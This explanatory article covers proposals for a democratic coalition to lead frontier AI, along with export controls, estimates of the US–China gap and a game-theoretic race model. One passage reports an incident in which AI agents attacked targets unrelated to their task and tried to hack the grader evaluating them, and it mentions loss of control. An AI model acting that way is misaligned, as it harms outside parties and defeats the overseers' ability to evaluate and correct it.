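# Should democracies lead frontier AI? Entente strategies and regime type as a test for who may build

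## What does it mean to put democracies first in AI?

A democracies-first strategy is a plan for democratic states to gain and keep the lead in the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) before they settle terms with the rest of the world. American company executives, researchers and former officials have proposed several versions since 2024. The best known is the "entente strategy" of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. A coalition of democracies would gain a lead, turn it into military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to states that support the coalition.

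Supporters believe that a lead in AI could give a country an overwhelming military advantage. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could resemble Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Supporters also fear that AI could make it easier for an autocracy to repress its own people. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that repressive governments have always needed people to do the watching and enforcing, and that AI may remove that need. If both beliefs are right, a great deal depends on the leading state's regime type, or form of government, such as liberal democracy, electoral democracy or autocracy.

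"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build them using very large amounts of computing power, and the same model can write software, analyse a contract and search a computer network for weaknesses. As of December 2026, the strongest models open to the public are American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled labs trying to reach the frontier. In practice, then, a lead for "democracies" in models is a lead for American companies. Other democracies matter because of what they contribute to the hardware.

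### Why chips give a few states the power to exclude others

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the inputs to training a frontier model as chips, talent, data and energy. A government can do little to keep talent, data or energy from a large rival. Anthropic acknowledges that Chinese labs have world-class researchers, cheap and abundant energy, and plenty of data. Chips are easier to withhold because they are physical goods that are shipped across borders, and very few firms can make the best ones.

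Compute, the computing power these specialised chips supply, also affects the pace of AI progress more than the other inputs do. For more than a decade, models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more compute and data, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Developers also need compute to run research experiments and to serve customers once a model exists. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) concludes that competence in AI is widespread and that available computing power may be what separates countries.

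No country makes an advanced AI chip by itself. Nvidia and AMD design chips in the United States, and TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones in Taiwan. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. South Korean firms, including Samsung, make much of the high-bandwidth memory that the processors use, and Japanese firms supply chipmaking machines and materials. (Zelikow and colleagues add Israel to the list.) The first five places all have elected governments, and the whole strategy depends on the industry having developed there. The plan calls for a coalition because production is spread across several countries. If Washington stopped selling chips while Dutch and Japanese firms kept selling the machines, China could build up its own production much faster.

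Governments withhold chips through export controls, rules that restrict the sale of chips, chipmaking machines or AI models to listed countries or buyers. Three successive US administrations have restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs and favours tighter rules, cites an estimate that the Chinese firm Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

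The same paper also documents ways around the controls. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which the rules allow because they cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Some Chinese labs also carry out what Anthropic calls distillation attacks, in which they open thousands of fake accounts, collect an American model's answers in bulk, and train their own models on them. Executives at leading Chinese labs name the shortage of compute as a chief constraint, so the controls do seem to slow the labs, but they have not kept them far from the frontier.

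### The four steps

Versions of the strategy differ over who belongs to the coalition and how soon it bargains, but they share a skeleton.

1. The coalition gains a lead by securing its chip supply and building more capable models quickly.
2. It denies rivals the inputs, mainly chips and the machines that make them.
3. It offers benefits to outsiders, such as access to AI services or to the products of AI, in return for their support or for limits on their own AI work.
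4. It settles terms with the remaining rivals from a position of strength.

Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, covers all four in a few sentences, which Tegmark (2024) quotes and attacks in *The Hopium Wars*. Military superiority is "the stick" and a share of the benefits is "the carrot". Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1953 American initiative that promised countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up military uses. Under this plan, as more of the world joins, the last adversaries become isolated and are eventually better off taking the same deal.

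Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, would wait longer before offering China a deal. In a passage from his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), the United States makes the offer only when it is clear that it will win. China would then get a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for accepting nonproliferation and safety rules. In his 2026 essay, Amodei puts more emphasis on coalition membership. Members share chips freely with one another, and the coalition starts with like-minded democracies and expands as joining becomes more attractive and staying outside less so.

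The steps can support one another. Denial protects the coalition's lead, and that lead gives outsiders a reason to join. But benefit-sharing can also undermine denial. A coalition that sends chips abroad to attract partners creates more places where a rival can buy or rent them, and reports of Chinese companies training models in Southeast Asia suggest that this is already happening.

### The word "entente"

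*Entente* is French for "understanding". In diplomacy, the word is associated with the Entente Cordiale of 1904, in which Britain and France settled their colonial disputes, and with the 1907 alignment of Britain, France and Russia. The 1907 group was not limited to democracies, since Tsarist Russia was an autocracy.

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, attributes the AI usage to Amodei and to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that works on public policy. He adds that others privately call the same strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". People at RAND have certainly argued for something similar. Jason Matheny, who headed the institute at the time, was a co-author of the paper by Zelikow and colleagues, which urges the United States to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. But RAND's researchers do not all push one line. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics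 of AGI*, describe their programme there as one that runs on debate and disagreement. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.)

*Infinite Potential*, a RAND report by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), uses "entente" in nearly the opposite sense, for an understanding with China. It describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised a simulated US government. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed the AGI threshold itself and asked for government support. Participants who worried most about falling behind recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up absolute advantage over China to reach an entente with it.

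The role-play shows that the groups' disagreement had less to do with how people felt about democracy than with whether they saw losing to China or the AI itself as the greater danger. It cannot show which group was right.

### Three different claims

"Democracies should lead in AI" can mean at least three things, and a good argument for one often supports another only weakly.

The most modest reading is that democracies should not fall behind, so a tie would satisfy it. The case for it is mostly defensive. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure. Someone can accept this argument and want only parity and good defences.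 The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States keep its technology from aiding China's AI and open diplomatic channels on AI with both its allies and China (CNAS, 2026). Tegmark's alternative to the entente would also meet this standard, if it worked. The United States and China would each forbid AGI at home until its builders could show they could control it, and neither would get ahead.

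A stronger claim is that democracies should hold a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to let them set terms that rivals cannot refuse. Amadori and colleagues call an extreme form of this a "decisive strategic advantage" and reconstruct the reasoning as follows. At some point AI systems do most of the work of AI research. How fast AI improves then depends on how good the best available AI is at research, so the leader moves faster than its rivals, and a lead of months grows until nobody can close it. The leader uses the same systems to develop drone swarms, missile defence and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Eventually it can disarm its rivals with little harm to itself.

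This argument has two weaknesses. The gap is sure to widen only if the follower cannot copy the leader, and distillation is a way of copying. The argument also assumes that the leader keeps control of its own systems. Tegmark thinks it will not, because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to prevent a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Not all supporters of a lead accept the winner-takes-all picture, either. Anthropic wants a "commanding lead" but says that the contest has no finish line at which one side wins for good.

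Anthropic argues that democracies should seek a wide lead rather than a tie because a close race is itself dangerous. Companies under pressure release models sooner and take fewer precautions, and governments delay regulation for fear of losing ground. A wide lead would leave room for caution and give Beijing more reason to cooperate. This is probably the best argument for wanting more than parity, but taken alone it would favour a wide Chinese lead just as much, so the case for a democratic lead also depends on the further premise about regime type.

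In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) object that a crash programme to monopolise advanced AI assumes rivals will accept a lasting imbalance rather than act to prevent it. They prefer deterrence among several powers, combined with nonproliferation. North (2025), a commentator who annotated Amodei's 2024 essay, argues that autocrats could do great harm with primitive AI, at home and abroad, even if the West's is better. This is a stronger objection to the essay's aim of preventing human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries than to its other aim, keeping democracies from being overpowered.

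The most demanding claim is that only democracies should be allowed to build frontier AI. Amodei does not frame the issue as one of permission. Under the 2026 essay's proposal, countries that are "less naturally aligned" could join the coalition if they met its standards. That is closer to a conduct test, which bases membership on what a state does rather than on its form of government. Yet the 2024 bargain ends with outsiders giving up the competition, and Aschenbrenner's ends with a nonproliferation regime. If either plan fully succeeded, the coalition could be the only builder left, even if no one had argued that it had a right to be.

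The nearest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and is named in the title of *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The treaty divides states into those that may hold nuclear weapons and those that may not, but it does so by date, not by regime type. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so the Soviet Union and China both qualified. Zelikow and colleagues favour a democratic coalition but call it premature and unwise to copy the nuclear split between "haves" and "have nots".

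A handful of democracies control the chip supply chain, which gives them the power to exclude others. Whether they should use that power is disputed. A lead might lower the danger, but the effort to gain one might make China race harder. Outsiders would have to believe that the benefits will continue after they have given up their own leverage, and somebody would have to decide which states count as democracies and what happens to a member that stops being one. It is also unclear whether democracies keep their commitments and restrain their own power well enough for others to trust them with this much of it. The companies that recommend the plan stand to profit from it, and much of the world may see a group of rich states that holds the key technology and rewards good behaviour as similar to an old colonial arrangement. If democratic government does not give a state a greater right to build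 frontier AI, what other rule should decide who may?

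## What do the main proposals say?

Between June and December 2024, American authors published four plans for a democratic lead in AI. All four assume that the United States and its allies are ahead and could stay there. They differ most in what outsiders would have to do to join. One author would ask them to give up their most ambitious AI projects, another would ask them to regulate, and Amodei would ask them to help promote democracy, which is much more to ask of an autocratic government. In 2026 Amodei and Anthropic rewrote the best known of these plans, changing first what they would ask of new members and then how fast the members themselves should develop AI.

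### The 2024 plans

Aschenbrenner's plan came first and is the most military. "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with better sensors and guided weapons routed a large Iraqi army and lost only a few hundred soldiers. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to squeeze decades of weapons research into a few years, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage over Iraq. He also wants the lead as a safety margin. He argues that a two-year lead, unlike a two-month one, would let a country stop for some months to fix a dangerous model.

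He puts less faith in chip controls than later authors do. He thinks China could make or obtain a great many chips and could build power stations faster than the United States, so he worries most about China stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the research secrets behind them. He expects Washington to bring the work into some form of government project by 2027 or 2028.

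Aschenbrenner proposes two groups of partners, with an inner group of democracies building superintelligence together. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain would contribute the AI laboratory DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain, and NATO members would contribute their industry. A much wider group, which could include autocracies, would receive the peaceful benefits and a promise that the builders would not use superintelligence against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. Regime type therefore decides only who builds, and autocracies could share the benefits without becoming democracies. Even China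 could receive these terms once it had clearly lost the race to superintelligence.

A month later, Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed something closer to a treaty in *Chips for Peace* (July 2024). Members would make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI at home to protect public safety and global security. They would share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with states that would otherwise get little. They would also coordinate, for instance through export controls on chips, to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments.

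O'Keefe would use export controls to keep a state from gaining an advantage by ignoring rules that everyone else obeys, whereas Aschenbrenner would use them to stay ahead. O'Keefe's members need enough control of the supply chain to enforce the rules, which is much less than they would need to disarm a rival. They also accept the rules themselves before imposing them on anyone else. O'Keefe has the United States and its allies start the arrangement, but a state could keep all three commitments without holding elections, so his plan is the closest of the four to a conduct test.

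Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, is the most politically ambitious proposal. He sees no strong reason to expect that AI will favour democracy or peace by itself, so he thinks democracies have to bring that about. Their coalition needs a clear advantage, even if only a temporary one, which it would gain by scaling quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. If everything goes well, Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union dissolved and many people in the West believed, with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, that liberal democracy had no serious rival left.

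Amodei also suggests that a coalition with better AI might supply information and AI services to people inside autocracies, through channels their governments lack the skill to block or monitor. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, describes how this could lead to democratic reforms in China. The benefits of AI would first persuade autocracies not to attack democracies. AI would then defeat censorship and improve education, until the Chinese people themselves pushed through the reforms.

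Corr welcomes this prospect, but it makes the bargain harder for an autocratic government to accept. Aschenbrenner offers the losing side non-interference, whereas Amodei's 2024 plan asks an autocratic government to stop competing with a coalition that is also working to weaken the government's control over its citizens. A ruling party that understood the offer might well prefer to keep competing.

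At the end of the year, Zelikow, Cuéllar, Schmidt and Matheny published a more cautious plan, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts: Threat Assessment and Coalition Defense*. Philip Zelikow is a historian and former diplomat, and his co-authors had led the Carnegie Endowment, Google and RAND. The four focus mostly on what the American government has to learn. They argue that it cannot plan against hostile AI until it can find out for itself what the most dangerous models can do. They want the allies to have an advantage in the meantime, and they leave any grand settlement for later.

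### From promoting democracy to refusing repression

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei lists those who might use AI to seize or entrench power. The Chinese Communist Party still comes first, but the list also includes AI companies and democracies with strong AI. He proposes that democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at their own citizens. From there he hopes to build an international taboo against the worst uses of AI, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity. He had objected mostly to autocratic government in 2024, but now he also objected to particular practices, whoever carried them out.

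The essay also includes an early version of his later views on speed. Amodei still thought that stopping AI or slowing it substantially was untenable. But he thought democracies could hold autocracies back for a few years by refusing to sell them chips and chipmaking tools, and could use that time to build more carefully.

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic says it believes that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act in 2026. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In the one it wants, American models have that lead and are pulling further ahead. When an American lab makes a leap in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI firms find few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies, and Washington has the leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

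In the other 2028 scenario, Chinese models are cheap and only a few months behind. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across much of the developing world, and the Chinese state has adopted AI in its army and economy faster than its rivals have. This scenario explains why Anthropic lists four fronts in the competition: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and a country's political stability while AI disrupts its economy. Capability matters most, but a country could lead on it and still lose ground on the others.

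Anthropic therefore recommends that governments close the gaps in chip controls, including Chinese firms' use of rented overseas data centres. It also wants them to punish and deter distillation, and to promote exports of American AI before Chinese suppliers get a foothold. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightens the rules. The paper treats other countries mainly as customers and prospective partners, which can buy American hardware and models without having to promote democracy in return. Anthropic also supports AI safety talks with Chinese experts, but expects these to go best when the United States is far ahead.

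A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gave the coalition something closer to a charter, with six operating goals:

- Members share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and together deny them to adversaries.
- They coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, so that companies face compatible standards, and their police and intelligence services track misuse together.
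- They spread the economic benefits of AI within the coalition and help to bring them to developing countries. If members harmonised drug approval, for example, AI-designed medicines could reach patients sooner.
- They defend one another, with enough AI-driven cyberdefence, drones, manufacturing and classified computing power to go round, and they share intelligence.
- They reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.
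- They help each other through employment crises, which can spread across borders.

The goal of preventing repression takes the place that promoting democracy had in 2024. Amodei would still prefer that the world's most powerful nations be democracies, "or at least that strong protections exist against AI-driven repression". But any country that meets the coalition's standards may join, and members keep full authority over their own affairs.

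An autocracy could formally qualify under the new entry standard, which is based on conduct, but the safeguards would keep most autocracies out. Those Amodei describes include autonomous weapons that are accountable to courts and legislatures, a ban on using such weapons at home, and a right for anyone facing government action to use AI as capable as the government's. A ruler who could accept these limits would already be governing under law. Because the required conduct is hard to imagine without independent courts, the standard may admit nearly the same countries as a test of regime type would.

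If coalition members "must have safeguards" like those Amodei describes, the United States, the country at the centre of the coalition, would probably fall short until it changed its own laws. Amodei points out that current American law lets the government buy people's personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk, and he wants Congress to close that loophole. He does not name a body that would judge whether the country met the requirement.

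The ending has also changed. In the 2024 version, the last adversaries give up competing and take the deal, while in the June 2026 version the coalition keeps growing. Amodei would like the entire world to join eventually, but if some regimes remain committed to repression, he expects the coalition to be well placed to "contain and outcompete" them. This is more plausible than an eternal 1991 because it doesn't require adversaries to surrender, but it could also mean a standoff that lasts as long as those regimes do.

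His June essay is also in tension with his company's May paper. Anthropic wants to spread American AI around the world before Huawei gets there. Amodei thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as a tool of trade policy, with the aim of spreading a country's technology, because he expects AI to reshape world politics at least as much as nuclear weapons did. The two positions are compatible if America sells its best technology only to coalition members. But then each condition of membership gives some country a reason to buy from China instead, which is the outcome Anthropic warns about in its darker scenario for 2028.

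### Slowing down without losing the lead

Through the first half of 2026, Amodei still mainly wanted to widen the lead, but in September he proposed using some of it up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. Under this pacing, which he distinguishes from a halt, companies would continue training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

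Amodei gives two reasons for the change. The first is that since roughly the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, which alarmed him. A swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

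He does not think the people who called for a pause in 2023 were right at the time, because the models of that period were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. He compares trying to learn from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes current models could teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would now be well worth having.

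The September plan has three steps. First, frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that others can check whether the companies keep their promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

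Amodei does not insist on taking the steps strictly in order, but he ties the second to China. According to Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, a hostile commentary that quotes the essay at length, Amodei wants any slowdown to be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. If the companies slow down by more than that, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead. Those projects would then run the risks that the Americans had slowed down to avoid, and if they survived them, China could be in a position to dominate democracies militarily.

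So democracies acting alone can gain only as much time as their lead gives them. In May, Anthropic estimated, with much uncertainty, that America was ahead by "at least several months". Amodei wants an extra year or two, which would fit within the 12-to-24-month lead his company hopes for, but probably not within the lead it thought America had. Unless China agrees to slow down too, his pacing plan depends on chip controls working much better than they have so far.

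At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the domestic half of this into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, an analyst's newsletter, notes a change in method. In September Amodei had suggested either limiting the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities or blocking models that reach a given level of capability without matching safeguards. He now prefers the block, because it rewards a company for making its models safer. The government could stop a training run inside a lab as well as a public release.

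In 2024, Amodei asked AI companies and democratic governments to cooperate closely on a plan to scale quickly. He now wants an agency with the power to stop companies like his own from training their next model.

Amodei moved less on China. In Part 2, he proposes that the United States pursue coordination with Beijing on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that a week later Amodei said he would back a verifiable global freeze that included China, but not a delay by the United States alone. This is a smaller concession than it sounds, because he also regards verification as a serious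 obstacle.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks Amodei has the order wrong. Lifland notes that Amodei says little about international coordination, and infers that Amodei expects a domestic slowdown to make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown, and return to a cautious version of the race only if the talks failed.

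The proposals share the premise that a lead gives time to be careful, but they differ on how much time safety needs. If a year or two is enough, democracies might do most of the safety work by themselves and bargain with China afterwards. If it takes a decade, no proposed lead is long enough, and the agreement with China has to come first.

### What has not changed

Every version of Amodei's plan keeps advanced chips away from China. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in January 2025, some people concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei argued that the releases made the controls "even more existentially important", a line the newsletter ChinaTalk quoted when it interviewed him. That December, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within America's control that could let China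 close the gap.

Amodei kept to this position in his pacing essays. In September he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Amodei backed three bills: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He had already called the first two a good start in June. He also argued that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back.

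The purpose of the controls has changed more than the controls themselves. In 2024 they were meant to help democracies win quickly, and by the end of 2026 they were meant to let democracies go slowly without losing. The same measure can serve both purposes, and Amodei has worried about a military imbalance throughout. But because the change was mostly in purpose, his turn towards caution offered China very little that was new.

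Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry took the September essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, correctly pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over it. Amodei's answer, as in 2024, is that democracies will get better terms if they settle matters among themselves and negotiate from strength.

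A dash in the table marks a point on which the plan does not turn.

| Plan | Members | Lead they seek | What they withhold | What they offer | What they ask | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | United States and close democratic allies | One to three years in superintelligence | Model weights and research secrets | Peaceful benefits, no attack | No rival superintelligence projects, safety rules | Nonproliferation under American leadership, China last |
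| O'Keefe, July 2024 | United States and allies at first | Enough control of chips to enforce rules | Chips, from states that would undercut the rules | Benefits of safe AI | Regulation of frontier AI at home | Common rules and shared benefits |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Democracies | Clear advantage, even if temporary | Chips and chipmaking equipment | A widening share of the benefits | Support for promoting democracy | "Eternal 1991" |
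| Zelikow and colleagues, December 2024 | United States and allies | "Democratic advantage" | — | — | — | Open, with no early split into haves and have-nots |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Democracies | A buffer of a few years | Chips, chipmaking tools and data centres, from China | — | No AI-enabled totalitarianism | An international taboo |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | United States and allied democracies | 12 to 24 months | Chips, equipment, rented compute, model access | American AI for sale, safety talks | Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade | A continuing contest |
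| Amodei, June 2026 | Democracies first, then any state that meets the standards | Enough to contain and outcompete repressive regimes | Chips and equipment | Chips, economic benefits, mutual defence | Rejection of AI-powered repression, safeguards at home | The whole world, or containment of the rest |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Companies and governments in democracies | Enough to slow down without falling behind | Chips and equipment | Coordination on safety | Restraint that others can verify | Global pacing, if China complies |

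## Would a democratic lead reduce the danger or feed a race?

The United States has rarely had the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Even a 12-month lead would be near the top of that range, and the United States would have to maintain it.

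### Can a lead be won and held?

Anthropic expects the future to differ from the past because of chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The estimate comes from an analysis of the two companies' roadmaps, in which the share falls to 2% in 2027. Google and Amazon also make AI chips, so Nvidia is only part of the American supply. The elevenfold American advantage comes from another study and depends on tighter rules. Chinese factories have no extreme ultraviolet machines and cannot make high-bandwidth memory in bulk. Anthropic doubts that better algorithms will make up the difference, because finding them also takes compute.

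These are forecasts, and Anthropic has an interest in them, but a Chinese source lends them some support. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, gives an estimate that OpenAI has computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek has.

The models themselves looked much closer for most of 2026. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's annual AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), the model "all but erased" the American lead. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily,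 put the gap at around 3%.

Other tests showed a wider gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with CAISI's British counterpart, found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyberattack tasks than the newest frontier models. Huxiu reports that by early December no Chinese model was in the top ten of the ranking kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. In January the gap between the two countries had been four points. Part of the change came from a new version of the ranking, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks that a model carries out as an agent. But the best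 American score also rose by seven points in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score rose by one.

The harder tests probably deserve more weight, because a lab can train a model to do well on published questions, and the abilities that matter for cyberattacks or AI research involve long, unfamiliar tasks. Even so, an exact number of months is not very reliable. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that labs release models in jumps, so the measured lag depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the American model just above it or the one just below. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a possible lag of up to nine months in late November. That would be a real lead, but less than Anthropic wants.

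Chip smuggling, rented data centres abroad and distillation, which means training on another model's answers, all help Chinese labs to keep up. Anthropic cites reports from the US government and the press that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. Distillation also takes a good deal of compute, so tighter chip controls would make it harder. It doesn't work on a model that has not been released, because a lab cannot collect the model's answers. American companies could therefore protect part of their lead by keeping their strongest models to themselves, though they would sell less.

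China also has many more contenders. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American frontier labs and dozens of strong Chinese ones, with the Chinese group changing over time. An American plan that held back DeepSeek could still fail to stop a new Chinese lab from emerging as Moonshot did.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that Amodei never says which capabilities a lead covers, how large it has to be or how long it has to last. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other puts AI into more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Even with a better model, a country still needs minerals, factories and trained engineers to build drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he wants supporters of a lead to say specifically what one side could do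 to the other.

The complaint is a little unfair to Anthropic, which does give a number of months and lists adoption and distribution as separate fronts. But Anthropic has not explained what a country 12 months ahead could do that a country six months ahead could not, and without that explanation a lead of any size can seem too small.

### A model of the race

Anthropic's case for a wide lead rests partly on safety: a clear leader can afford to be careful, and companies in a close race cannot. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put a similar intuition into a small mathematical model. It makes these assumptions:

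- Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions cost speed. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody.
- Winning safely is worth 1. Seeing another team win safely is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it dreads a rival's victory as much as a disaster.

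Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the leader's capability is greater than the second team's by a gap Δ. The second team can still win by taking fewer precautions. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team has to go just below *s* − Δ to overtake it. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It will stay behind as long as

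(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the second team to overtake it. It therefore sets its safety level *s* to Δ/*e*, the gap between the teams divided by the enmity, or chooses complete safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

In a close race between bitter rivals, with a gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses safety of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and the chance of disaster is 87.5%. If the gap is 0.6 and the enmity stays the same, safety rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. Nobody can measure these quantities for real countries, so the percentages mean little by themselves. But the larger lead greatly reduces the danger in this example, which supports Anthropic's position.

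Reducing enmity also raises safety in the formula. In the close race, cutting enmity from 0.8 to 0.2 raises safety to 0.5 without changing the gap. With enmity still at 0.8, the leader would need a gap of 0.4, four times as large, to reach the same level of safety.

The derivation also depends on the second team's enmity, not the leader's. In this model, the more China dreads an American victory, the less cautious America can be. If a coalition doubles its lead but also makes its rival twice as afraid of losing, it is no safer. This is a problem for Amodei's 2024 plan, which would use the lead to gain military superiority in the hope of an "eternal 1991". If China would believe it, Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference looks better by this measure.

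Sharing the prize should help for the same reason. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extended the model to companies that promise to donate part of any enormous AI profits. The promise makes losing less painful, so it has the same effect as reducing enmity. Suppose the winner donates half, and the companies regard those donations as 20% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.8 then has the effect of 0.44, and safety in the close race rises from 0.125 to 0.225.

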